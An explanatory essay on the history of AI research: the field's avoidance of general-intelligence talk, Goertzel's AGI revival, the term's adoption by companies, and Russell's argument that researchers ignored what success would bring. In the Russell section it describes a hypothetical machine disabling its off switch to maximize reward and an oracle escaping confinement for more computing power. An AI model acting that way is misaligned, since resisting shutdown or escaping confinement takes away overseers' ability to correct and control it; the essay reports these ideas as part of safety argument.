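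The label "AI" later came back into use. Artzi credits the historian Stephanie Dick with observing that it came to machine learning from outside, through funding programs and communication with the public. Researchers who dropped the label in 1990, or accepted it later when it brought money, had not necessarily changed their minds about general intelligence.

### Conitzer's explanation

Vincent Conitzer combined these factors into one explanation in 2016, after Nick Bostrom's talk on superintelligence at that year's AAAI conference divided his colleagues. He began with the cycle of extravagant promises, disappointing results and lost funding, which had also damaged AI's reputation among other academics.

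Conitzer writes that researchers responded by seeking rigor and respect. Some stopped calling their work AI, while others kept the label but chose narrower problems. These problems stood in the way of AI as a whole, and solving them often brought immediate benefits. Planning research, for example, produced software that scheduled the Hubble Space Telescope's observations. Researchers also avoided philosophy. In a typical introductory course, including Conitzer's own, the professor might spend part of a lecture on whether a computer can understand anything, and then teach students to write a program that plays Connect Four. Researchers thought technical results were where they could make progress and "win respect in the eyes of their scientific peers".

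Conitzer thinks this history left the field determined to avoid "at all costs" anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype or lay outside science. In his account, researchers came to see the field's standing as threatened both by false exaggerations, such as that an existing program understands English, and by speculation that is merely hard to test, such as that machines may surpass people in a hundred years. He does not say when this happened or who decided it. One plausible reason is that outsiders, who remembered the failed forecasts, could not easily tell a careful guess about the future from another inflated promise, so researchers were safer offering neither.

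He also gives reasons why researchers could ignore superintelligence that have little to do with reputation. Researchers had seen special-purpose techniques solve problems, such as chess, that they had once expected to require general intelligence. They came to conclude from each success that the hard part of AI must lie elsewhere.

In the ethics and safety chapter they chaired for AAAI in 2025, Conitzer and Stuart Russell add that once researchers had learned not to speculate about the future, philosophers such as Bostrom "took over this role". This probably strengthened the norm, because once philosophers were the main people discussing superintelligence, a computer scientist who joined them could seem to be leaving science. Conitzer and Russell also call it a "norm", and write that leading academics have recently "bucked" it by signing statements such as the 2023 open letter that called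 for a pause in training the largest AI systems.

They also note that people worried about immediate harms, such as unfair algorithms, got somewhat more support from academic AI, including conferences of their own. In 2016 Conitzer had likewise found his colleagues more comfortable discussing autonomous weapons and unemployment. The community seems to have objected mainly to claims about a distant future that nobody could check. Concern for its image does not fully explain this, since autonomous weapons and unemployment also make AI look bad.

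All this evidence is testimony from participants. AAAI's chapter cites Conitzer's article for the passage about philosophers. Conitzer, Mitchell and Nilsson each described their own profession from memory, and none of them measured how often researchers avoided the subject or what happened to those who discussed it.

### Silence and private opinion

If such a norm existed, AI researchers' public silence would be a poor guide to what they thought. *Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when many people privately hold a view but keep quiet because each believes the others reject it.

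A hypothetical example shows how one person can determine whether the silence lasts. Ten researchers all think AGI is worth discussing, but they differ in how many others must speak before they will. One needs 1 other person, another needs 2, and so on up to 10. Nobody speaks, because everybody is waiting for someone else to begin. If a researcher who needs nobody replaces the one who needs 10, the newcomer speaks, which is enough for the researcher who needs 1. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the researcher who needs 2, and this continues until all ten are talking, even though the other nine have the same opinions as before.

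A small change can also stop the process. Suppose the newcomer is present, but the researcher who needed 1 other speaker now needs 2. The newcomer speaks, and nobody follows. To an observer, the group seems to contain one eccentric and nine sensible people who disagree, although all ten share the same view. Two people speaking up together would be enough to start the others, which is one reason the AGI workshop and conferences of the 2000s could matter even though few people attended.

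The example shows that pluralistic ignorance could have kept AI researchers quiet, but not that it did. To find out, someone would have had to ask them privately what they believed and what they thought their colleagues believed. Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey on the timing of human-level AI between Donald Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005, so there is no good record of private opinion to compare with the public silence for more than thirty years, a period that includes both supposed winters. Many researchers may have kept quiet because they feared ridicule, and many others because they thought human-level AI was too far off to be worth discussing.

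### The case for caution

The norm probably had drawbacks. Conitzer recalls that most AI and machine learning researchers dismissed the work that led to deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, until the few who persisted with it got impressive results. This shows that a field can be badly wrong about which ideas deserve respect, although the neglected work was not forbidden speculation, since neural networks were a technique that people could test.

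Still, researchers had good reasons to want such a norm. McCarthy and Winston both describe funders and laboratories pushing each other toward larger claims, and a laboratory that stayed modest risked losing funding to less scrupulous rivals. A shared expectation of restraint would put honest researchers at less of a disadvantage. The appeals of 1984 did not prevent the crash, and nobody has measured how much credibility the field's later caution won back. But the field had little chance of regaining other scientists' trust by issuing new forecasts while the old ones were failing.

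McDermott's 1976 test was still useful in 2021, when Mitchell applied it to the benchmarks researchers use to compare programs. Several had names such as "reading comprehension" or "language understanding", and when programs beat the human scores on them, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. The benchmarks covered only limited versions of those skills, and programs could pass many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts, so the scores did not establish that the programs of the time could read as people do.

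Working on narrow problems gave researchers results that they and others could check. The people who ran the Hubble telescope could see whether a scheduling program produced usable schedules, and rival researchers could try to write a better program. Nobody could similarly test Simon's forecast that machines would match the whole range of human thought in a "visible future".

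## The researchers who revived the goal of general intelligence in the 2000s

Most of the people who made general intelligence an open research goal again worked at the edge of academic AI or outside it. Ben Goertzel, their main organizer, had wanted to build such machines since childhood. He took his doctorate in mathematics because the narrow AI that computer science departments favored in the 1980s did not interest him, then taught at several universities before moving into the software industry. In Muehlhauser's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel says he made no effort to win over other researchers until about 2002 because it "just seemed hopeless". He also says that one of his main goals was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects.

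### How AGI got its name

Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of chapters by researchers trying to build machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. They had to search for contributors. Goertzel's working title was "Real AI", the term he used in private, but he knew it would annoy people who built narrow systems, since those were real too. He emailed friends for other ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but accepted it as the best option he had.

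Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* explains why the editors did not use "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's preferred term. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built systems like Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" to mean the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "Artificial general intelligence" recalled both the familiar name of the field and the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel admits that "general" is a problem, because any real system will be better at some things than others. He rejected both "Real AI" and "strong AI" partly because he wanted to reopen the subject without offending colleagues.

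A few years later, Goertzel learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in passing in a 1997 article about future technologies and their risks. This is the earliest known use of the phrase.

Goertzel's two accounts agree on who proposed the name and why, but he misremembers some dates. He says the book came out in 2005, though Springer's edition is dated 2007, and he puts his first meeting with Gubrud in 2009 in one account and 2010 in the other.

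### The workshop and the evidence of concealment

Goertzel began to organize a community in 2005 with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main aim was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biological problems of extending life, and asked for help raising money. Klein had little success with investors and concluded that they first had to raise the subject's profile. They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. To attract the right people, they charged nothing and covered the costs themselves, mostly from Klein's savings. Goertzel invited researchers from his own social network, which he describes as fairly small.

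He says the workshop showed him how many AI researchers were "secretly harboring AGI interests and ambitions", and even research projects, which they kept quiet "because of the reputation risk". Many of them wanted to talk about AGI, he says, but were ashamed to admit it to their peers. The organizers held the first full conference at the University of Memphis in 2008 and have held one every year since.

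This is the most direct testimony that AI researchers hid an interest in general intelligence, and it fits the pattern of pluralistic ignorance. If some researchers described whole general-intelligence projects as something else, a count of papers on the subject would understate how much work was going on. But Goertzel gives no names or numbers. His guests came through his own contacts, who were more likely than most researchers to share his interests, and as an organizer seeking funds, he benefited from believing in a large hidden following. His account establishes that some researchers concealed their interest, but not how common this was.

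Legg began a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003, a year or so after suggesting the term AGI, and says he left it out of his thesis because it was too controversial. In *Genius Makers*, Cade Metz's history of deep learning, Legg recalls that around 2007 colleagues considered anyone who talked about general AI eccentric at best and delusional at worst. Later, when he interviewed applicants at DeepMind, he often brought up how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He told TIME he wanted to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers".

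Legg and Goertzel both describe ridicule, but neither says that he lost a job or a grant over AGI. They had also worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Legg's thesis won a prize, even though its title, *Machine Super Intelligence*, was bolder than one containing "artificial general intelligence" would have been. His examiners evidently accepted the subject, perhaps because he treated it mathematically. He then got a postdoctoral position at University College London.

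### Established allies

The revival had supporters within the AI establishment. Nils Nilsson, who later complained that his colleagues worried too much about respectability, published *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* in AAAI's magazine in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, a program would have to be able to do the jobs people are paid to do.

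The test also gives a scale, because researchers can measure progress by the share of jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson's Stanford lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) took examples from an official American list of more than 1,500 jobs, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, computer programmer and marriage counselor. Employers would not have to replace anyone. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, notes that Nilsson first required programs to be able to perform the jobs, then relaxed this so that the potential to automate them was enough. Whether a machine counts as intelligent therefore doesn't depend on wages, regulation or customers' preferences.

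A laboratory could raise its score on Nilsson's test by writing 300 separate programs, one for each job. Nilsson argued instead for a single general-purpose system that starts with a modest set of built-in abilities and can learn, or be taught, any of thousands of jobs. But his test measures what machines can do, so a high score would not by itself show whether the laboratory had built one system or 300 separate programs.

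In the 2008 lecture, Nilsson listed AI's many techniques and the fields that used them, from genomics to aeronautics. He then told the students that little work was being done toward human-level AI, and asked why. He also showed them a graph, credited to the AI researcher Peter Hart, of AI's progress by the age of the person it could match. The graph paired 1970 with a diagnostician of about 40 and 2005 with a hot-rod driver of about 20. A ten-year-old came last, with question marks in place of a date. The joke was that AI had mastered expert skills first but still lacked abilities every child has.

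Other mainstream researchers were discussing the same goal. AAAI hosted a symposium on achieving human-level intelligence in 2004. John Laird and Pat Langley, both well-known academics, ran two workshops on evaluating human-level AI, in Ann Arbor in late 2008 and in Tempe in early 2009. Paul Rosenbloom, who had helped build the cognitive architecture Soar with Laird and Allen Newell, regularly attended the AGI conferences. AAAI let the conference organizers advertise in its magazine and send postcards to its members.

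This record shows that the profession did not forbid the subject outright, but the people who spoke most freely had the least to lose. Nilsson was an emeritus professor with a secure reputation, and Goertzel made his living outside universities. Legg, who left the term out, still had a degree to earn.

### What the movement proposed to build

Goertzel kept the conferences neutral about methods. He thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one particular approach, and he wanted a community in which people who disagreed about methods could share the goal. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), written after a 2009 workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, and published in AAAI's magazine, was the fullest statement of that shared goal. Goertzel and his eleven coauthors wanted systems with the broad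 range of intelligence found in people. They noted that Deep Blue could beat the world chess champion but could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

They began with a slightly modified list of requirements that Laird and a colleague had drawn up. Eight describe the agent, its tasks and its environment. For instance, the environment should be complex and open, and the agent should persist over a long time with limited computing power. Another twelve describe the system's internal design. The system must take on new tasks without reprogramming, represent many kinds of knowledge, reason about its own thinking and learn continuously. It must also "realize a symbol system", meaning that it represents things with symbols and manipulates those symbols, as most AI programs had done since the 1950s.

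To organize the milestones, the authors used two theories of how children develop. One axis of their map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's perception and movement to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through speech, help from others and the tools of their culture. Nilsson's employment test stands at the far corner, as full human-level AGI. The authors then placed other scenarios on the map, each combining a set of tasks with a setting:

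- In *general video-game learning*, a program would get only the picture, the sound, the controls and the score, and would have to learn games that its makers had never seen.
- In a *virtual or robot preschool*, it would face tasks that psychologists give to small children. In one, Sam sees Ben put a ball in a red box and leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. The program must say where Sam thinks the ball is.
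- In the *Wozniak test*, which the authors named after a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot would knock at an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste. It could ask questions but could not accept physical help.

The researchers wrote that most ten-year-olds can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen after a little practice. To do the same, a robot would have to combine vision, speech, planning and object handling, and it would have to find the problems as well as solve them. They thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because a team's only economical approach would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

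These researchers recognized that developers could handle a long list of tasks with what programmers call a big switch statement, code that identifies each task and hands it to a specialized program. The employment test has the same weakness. To address it, they proposed a few dozen related tasks, each fairly broad, in a setting that the developers could not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. A system that did well on half of the competency areas, in several scenarios, would justify a claim to "very substantial progress". One that did well on 90% would be close to general intelligence.

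Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, took a more mathematical approach. They defined an agent's intelligence as the average reward it would earn across every possible environment that gives rewards, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight, so success in an environment with a 3-bit program counts four times as much as success in one with a 5-bit program. By this measure even a perfect chess program scores poorly, because it earns almost nothing outside chess.

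The definition gives the vague word "general" a precise meaning. But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Adams and colleagues added that the definition does not capture the "human-level" part of the goal. People do best in environments like those in which human intelligence develops, and no one knew how to describe those environments formally.

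The roadmap has milestones but no dates. It broke the rule against discussing human-level AI but followed an older rule, ignored by Simon and Minsky, against promising it. A skeptic could reply that without a deadline, no one can ever say the goal has been missed. The scenarios partly answer this objection because people can check whether a robot has completed a task such as making coffee.

### What the movement achieved

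The movement had little success as a technical program. Adams and colleagues thought that, apart from the technical and theoretical problems, the greatest obstacle was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results. Today's leading systems came from large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and their developers neither waited for a shared framework nor built in the symbol system that the roadmap listed as a requirement. Adams and colleagues included deep learning as one of several approaches, but they assumed its practitioners would start with perception and movement and come to language later, whereas large language models learned language first. They had sensibly refused to fix the order in which abilities should appear, because rival groups were pursuing them in opposite orders.

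Their video-game scenario came closer to later research. In 2013 DeepMind introduced a program that learned several Atari games from the screen image and the score, much as the scenario required. The resemblance does not prove that the roadmap influenced DeepMind, but Legg had spent years thinking about agents that earn rewards in unfamiliar environments.

The movement had more influence through its vocabulary and a few of its members. Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, intending to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's other problems. Stating that goal in public was still uncomfortable. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk Hassabis gave in San Francisco in August 2010, in which he told the audience he would discuss approaches to building AGI but stalled before saying the term.

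Hassabis had settled on building AGI by the end of his doctorate, according to the blog Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about him. He did not get this ambition from the AGI conferences. Legg connected him to people who already took the idea seriously, including Kurzweil, Hutter and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Legg later recruited Hutter to DeepMind.

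OpenAI adopted AGI as its aim partly through rivalry with DeepMind. Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, but that team never formed. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's book quotes its account of a 2015 DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, which Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended. In that account, Hassabis believed that they used what they heard there about DeepMind's plans to double-cross him by backing a competitor.

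Goertzel believes his community-building had a serious impact, but he says it can't be assessed because nobody knows how the field would have developed without him. Hassabis would probably have pursued general intelligence under some other name. The conferences did make it easier for researchers to find each other, and they spread the term "AGI" before companies had money to spend on it.

### The futurist connection

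The revival's ties to futurism also gave cautious researchers a new reason to stay away. Klein had come to AGI through his interest in immortality, and he later did much of the organizing behind Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found. Goertzel was vice chairman of Humanity+, an organization of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging. In a 2010 passage reproduced on the website Globaia, he predicted "spacetime engineering and scientific 'future magic'" far beyond present understanding. Even Legg made his 2028 forecast after reading a futurist's book, Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

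The talk of immortality and spacetime engineering could have put researchers off for reasons unrelated to the winters. They could also easily have judged the technical papers by their authors' associates, especially since futurists wrote many of the published forecasts of human-level AI. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that anyone starting such a community must tolerate "getting called foolish multiple times", including by people they respect. He didn't say whether his critics objected to AGI itself or to these other ideas, so it is unclear whether their scorn reflected a lesson learned from past failures.

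The same connections provided funding and an audience, which universities did not. Klein's savings paid for much of the first workshop. Hassabis gave his 2010 talk at the Singularity Summit, a futurist meeting whose attendees were already interested in AGI.

### From embarrassment to company goal

Within a decade of that talk, large companies were naming AGI as their purpose. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's test, except that he required only acceptable work, not better work than people do. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that such definitions mostly suit the companies and believers who use them. Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no short definition of AGI, while a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied it to a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit.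 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to lead colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" Enthusiasm was not universal even at DeepMind, where an internal AGI community that Legg had started had about 600 members in 2023, around a quarter of the staff.

The term AGI became more contested as systems improved. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have an AGI-level system internally by the end of the year, according to ZN.UA's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived.

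The community that Goertzel had organized responded by asking for evidence. Its AGI Society published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of proof. The society compared Astra's abilities with tests that researchers had proposed. One was ARC-AGI-3, in which a program must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals without instructions, much as in the roadmap's video-game scenario. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. This gap makes it hard to choose one score as the measure of the model's generality.

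Legg also thinks the announcements were premature. He told the Financial Times, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), that Astra could do impressive things but that he didn't think it met OpenAI's own definition of AGI. He still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He defined his terms on a DeepMind podcast in December 2025, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. A minimal AGI no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person. A full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including feats like inventing new physics, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg has given the same date for well over a decade, but in 2011 it was for "human-level machine intelligence", so he has been consistent only if that meant roughly what he now calls minimal AGI.

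Legg made these remarks as he, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google launched an institute to study AGI and its effects on society. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their opening essay sets a demanding standard for AGI, requiring it to show all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The three directors acknowledge that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but write that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Their stated concerns include the possible loss of control over self-improving systems.

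## The argument that AI never asked what would follow success

Companies now pursue AGI openly, but the ambition is as old as the field. Stuart Russell, who co-chaired AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, argues that researchers worked toward it for decades while hardly considering what would happen if they succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls a David Lodge novel in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading critics what follows if everyone agrees with them. The critics are dismayed, because they had thought mainly about beating each other. Russell realized that someone could ask AI's leaders a similar question, "What if you succeed?"

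### Russell's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's goal has always been human-level or superhuman machines.
2. Its standard methods give a machine a fixed objective, which becomes dangerous when the machine is very capable and the objective is wrong.
3. Researchers gave little or no thought to what would happen if they succeeded.
4. The field was therefore unprepared when rapid progress came.

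The first premise fits the founders better than many of their successors. After the slump of the late 1980s, a researcher who wrote scheduling software for a telescope could have said that success meant a better schedule. Russell answers that work on narrow applications often produces general techniques, so researchers can bring human-level AI closer without meaning to.

The second premise concerns what AI researchers mean by intelligence. They call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, which people supply. Control engineers, economists and statisticians use much the same scheme, which Russell calls the "standard model". It causes little trouble while machines are weak. But if a powerful machine's objective omits something people care about, the machine may sacrifice it. In Russell's example, people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification,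 and it invents a catalyst that works quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Turning the machine off may not be possible, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a machine gets 10 points for delivering coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so it averages 9.5 points. If it can disable the switch and loses only 0.1 points by doing so, it gets 9.9. A machine that maximizes its score will therefore disable the switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

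Russell's remedy is a machine that pursues people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are. Suppose it assigns a plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth minus 20. Going ahead is worth 4 points on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop a bad one, the average rises to 8, so the machine does better by leaving its off switch working. The benefit shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes, and it disappears once the machine is certain that the plan is good.

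In 2018 Russell's research center at Berkeley held a workshop on what participants would do if they knew superintelligence was less than ten years away. Russell said he would persuade developers to build only an "oracle", a system that answers questions but cannot act in the world, while researchers worked on making it safe. He also thought that an oracle might have reason to escape its confinement to get more computing power. Russell is one of the field's leading experts, and his plan relied on developers' restraint and unfinished research, which supports his claim that the field was unprepared.

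A field loses nothing by neglecting a question if early work on it would have been useless, so Russell still needs to show that researchers could have prepared. The best objections to his argument are to this unstated premise.

### From a textbook's last pages to a conference panel

Russell and Peter Norvig raised the question in 1995 in the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, whose final section was titled "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls that the section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. The third edition, in 2010, named the end of the human race as a possible result of AI's success. In the fourth, dated 2021, Russell and Norvig no longer assumed that a machine's objective is fixed and known to it. This change brought Russell's criticism of the standard model into the textbook's account of what AI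 is.

This history suggests that AI researchers could mention the subject. Two established researchers raised it during the lean years, when few students were taking AI (Russell's own course had 25 in 1990). Their book became the leading text in the field, and more than 1,300 universities use it. But a lecturer could easily skip the last section, and the two researchers risked less criticism by posing a question than they would have by trying to answer it. *Retrospect and Prospect*, the final chapter of another AI textbook, includes a section that can only "skim the surface" of social and ethical consequences.

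Russell recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but most of them were outsiders. In 2013 he chaired a panel on the question at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. A leading journal paid for the panel, which included Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI, and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. In his slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell told the audience that progress was accelerating and that the field might "soon have a roadmap", and then asked what would follow. The forecast gave listeners a reason to care about his question, but it also tied the question to the kind of prediction that cautious colleagues distrusted.

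### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, five years before the field had a name, Alan Turing warned that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He compared this to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel about a country that has banned machinery for fear of being ruled by it. In a radio talk the same year, Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as calling the prospect of machines taking control "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as expecting it within the next millennium if it came at all.

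Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave a more detailed warning in a lecture in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), discusses programs that learn, including one that could already beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener's main worry was that a machine could act faster than its operators could understand what it was doing, so they might not know until too late that they should stop it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have halted production six months earlier.

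Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene quickly enough must be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. Russell treats this as the first clear statement of what is wrong with the standard model, but his quotation leaves out Wiener's explanation about speed. Wiener argued that operators would lack the information to intervene in time, whereas Russell argues that the machine would have a reason to resist them. Wiener also shows that someone could warn about AI without making promises about its progress. His friends working on chess expected a master-level program in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction of his own.

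The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, was both more alarmed and more hopeful. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Gizmodo observes that people who quote this passage usually drop the condition, as Russell's 2013 slides did. They also tend to omit the opening of the paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which declares that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

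Good kept returning to the problem of control. According to Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk, Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers, but the proposal seems to have had no effect. Minsky also warned in 1984 that a small accident of careless design could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. None of these men started a research program on the subject. Burden (2023) describes most thinking about the problem before 2000 as "extremely speculative".

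### Why the winters did not start the silence

The neglect began in the optimistic years. Wiener complained in 1960 that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" because they assumed that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, and would therefore always remain under human control. He was describing the public more than AI researchers, but this reason for dismissing the danger did not depend on any memory of failed promises. In a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good found it "curious" that people so seldom discussed controlling such a machine outside science fiction. He published this a year before the government cancelled its machine translation projects and eight years before Lighthill's report.

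AI's leaders had no reason at that time to hide their hopes, and Simon and Minsky stated theirs publicly. It is too strong to say that they "never asked" what would follow success, since Simon wrote at length about which jobs people would keep. But the founders said much less about how people would control the machines, and Shannon treated a takeover as a problem for the distant future. The subject of control came up just as rarely in 1984, when money was plentiful and senior researchers met to discuss the field's prospects. This attitude existed before the first funding cuts and lasted through a boom, so it needs some explanation other than the AI winters.

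The simplest explanation for the field's neglect of what would follow success is that its machines were weak. Wiener wrote in 1964 that a poor understanding of human purposes had done little harm only because technical limits had kept people from acting on it fully. A researcher whose program stacked toy blocks could see no practical danger in giving it the wrong goal.

The winters could still have prolonged the silence. Anyone who asks what happens if AI succeeds supposes that it might, which sounds foolish or boastful in a field known for failing. Russell observes that calling AI powerful enough to have a global impact compliments the field. He means to reassure colleagues who hear his warnings as an attack, but his point also explains why a funder who remembered Simon's forecasts could have heard an AI researcher's warning as self-promotion. According to McCarthy, sponsors wanted yearly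 breakthroughs, which a study of distant success would not have produced. The slump also left fewer people to do such a study.

Good expected a superintelligent machine within a few decades. By the mid-1990s his dates had passed, and anyone who remembered them had some reason to group his warning with the other hype. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that, to their knowledge, Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky never said superintelligence was imminent. That holds for Turing and Wiener, but not for Good.

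No one has produced an example of a researcher who dropped the question for these reasons, and Russell does not use the winters to explain the neglect in his book. He recounts both slumps and concludes that they made the field more mathematical. He blames researchers' later dismissals of AI risk mostly on tribalism, the urge to defend AI against what looks like an attack. The AAAI chapter that Russell chaired with Conitzer six years later does blame the winters. Conitzer had been giving that explanation since 2016, so it may have come from him.

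### Was it too early to prepare?

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk to other kinds of scientific skepticism and suggests ways to reduce them among AI researchers. But some skeptics made arguments that deserve an answer.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about the abuse of genetics just after the discovery of DNA's structure. The history of genetics supports this comparison. Biologists learned the structure in 1953 but could not splice genes from different organisms until the early 1970s. Nautilus' *Will humans be able to control computers that are smarter than us* describes the unease in 1972, when the biochemist Paul Berg joined the genes of a virus possibly linked to cancer with genes from a gut bacterium. Biologists had waited about twenty years to worry, but they still acted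 in time. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1973 and 1975, and agreed to a moratorium and then to guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment.

Russell cites the same meetings as evidence that scientists can restrain dangerous research, but he thinks the lesson for AI is mixed. One American agency funded nearly all basic medical research and could enforce the guidelines. Editing human embryos, which more than fifty countries now prohibit, requires special equipment and belongs to a closely regulated branch of medicine. AI researchers can make progress at a whiteboard while working on something else, so regulators may have less warning and less control. AI's founders also announced their ambition at the start, whereas the discoverers of DNA's structure were not trying to build a rival to humanity. Vardi's comparison is a good argument against writing detailed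 safety rules in 1956, but a weaker one against working out what such rules would need to achieve.

Andrew Ng, a leading expert on machine learning who taught at Stanford, said that fearing superintelligent AI was "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Russell replies that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to prepare. The same reasoning applies when the date is uncertain. If it takes 30 years to learn how to control superhuman machines, and there is a 10% chance that they will arrive sooner than that, researchers who start today already run a 10% risk of being late.

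The asteroid comparison makes the decision look too easy, because an asteroid on a known course has a date and a target, and AI researchers in 1970 had neither. NASA's search for unknown asteroids, which Russell also mentions, is a fairer comparison. No known asteroid poses a significant risk over the next century, but NASA keeps looking because it has yet to find about 74% of the near-Earth objects larger than 460 feet. A similar effort in AI might have meant paying a few people to watch for progress and study the problem of control.

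Russell also rejects Ng's Mars analogy. Companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI, but not on moving billions of people to Mars. He thinks a closer comparison is a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This reply was much stronger in 2019 than it would have been in 1990, when funding had gone and few people were trying to build general intelligence.

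Russell sees a stranger kind of denial in a 2016 report from a long-term study of AI based at Stanford, which said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He compares this to cancer biologists announcing they had always known there would never be a cure. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he suspects that tribalism is the main reason for the denial. He may be reading too much into one sentence, since someone could doubt a race of robots will exist and still expect human-level software. Some researchers could also have sincerely lowered their expectations after watching general methods fail.

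### What researchers could have done before 2012

Another objection is that early safety researchers would have prepared for the wrong kind of machine. For most of the field's history, the leading programs manipulated symbols using rules people had written. Today's systems are neural networks that learn from data, and their makers cannot find their goals by reading the code. So detailed safeguards for expert systems would probably be useless by now.

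In his paper, Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", a better guess than most of his contemporaries made. He also expected his "subassembly" theory, a modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's ideas about groups of brain cells, to explain part of the machine's behavior. But engineers built large neural networks without that theory, and it doesn't help control them.

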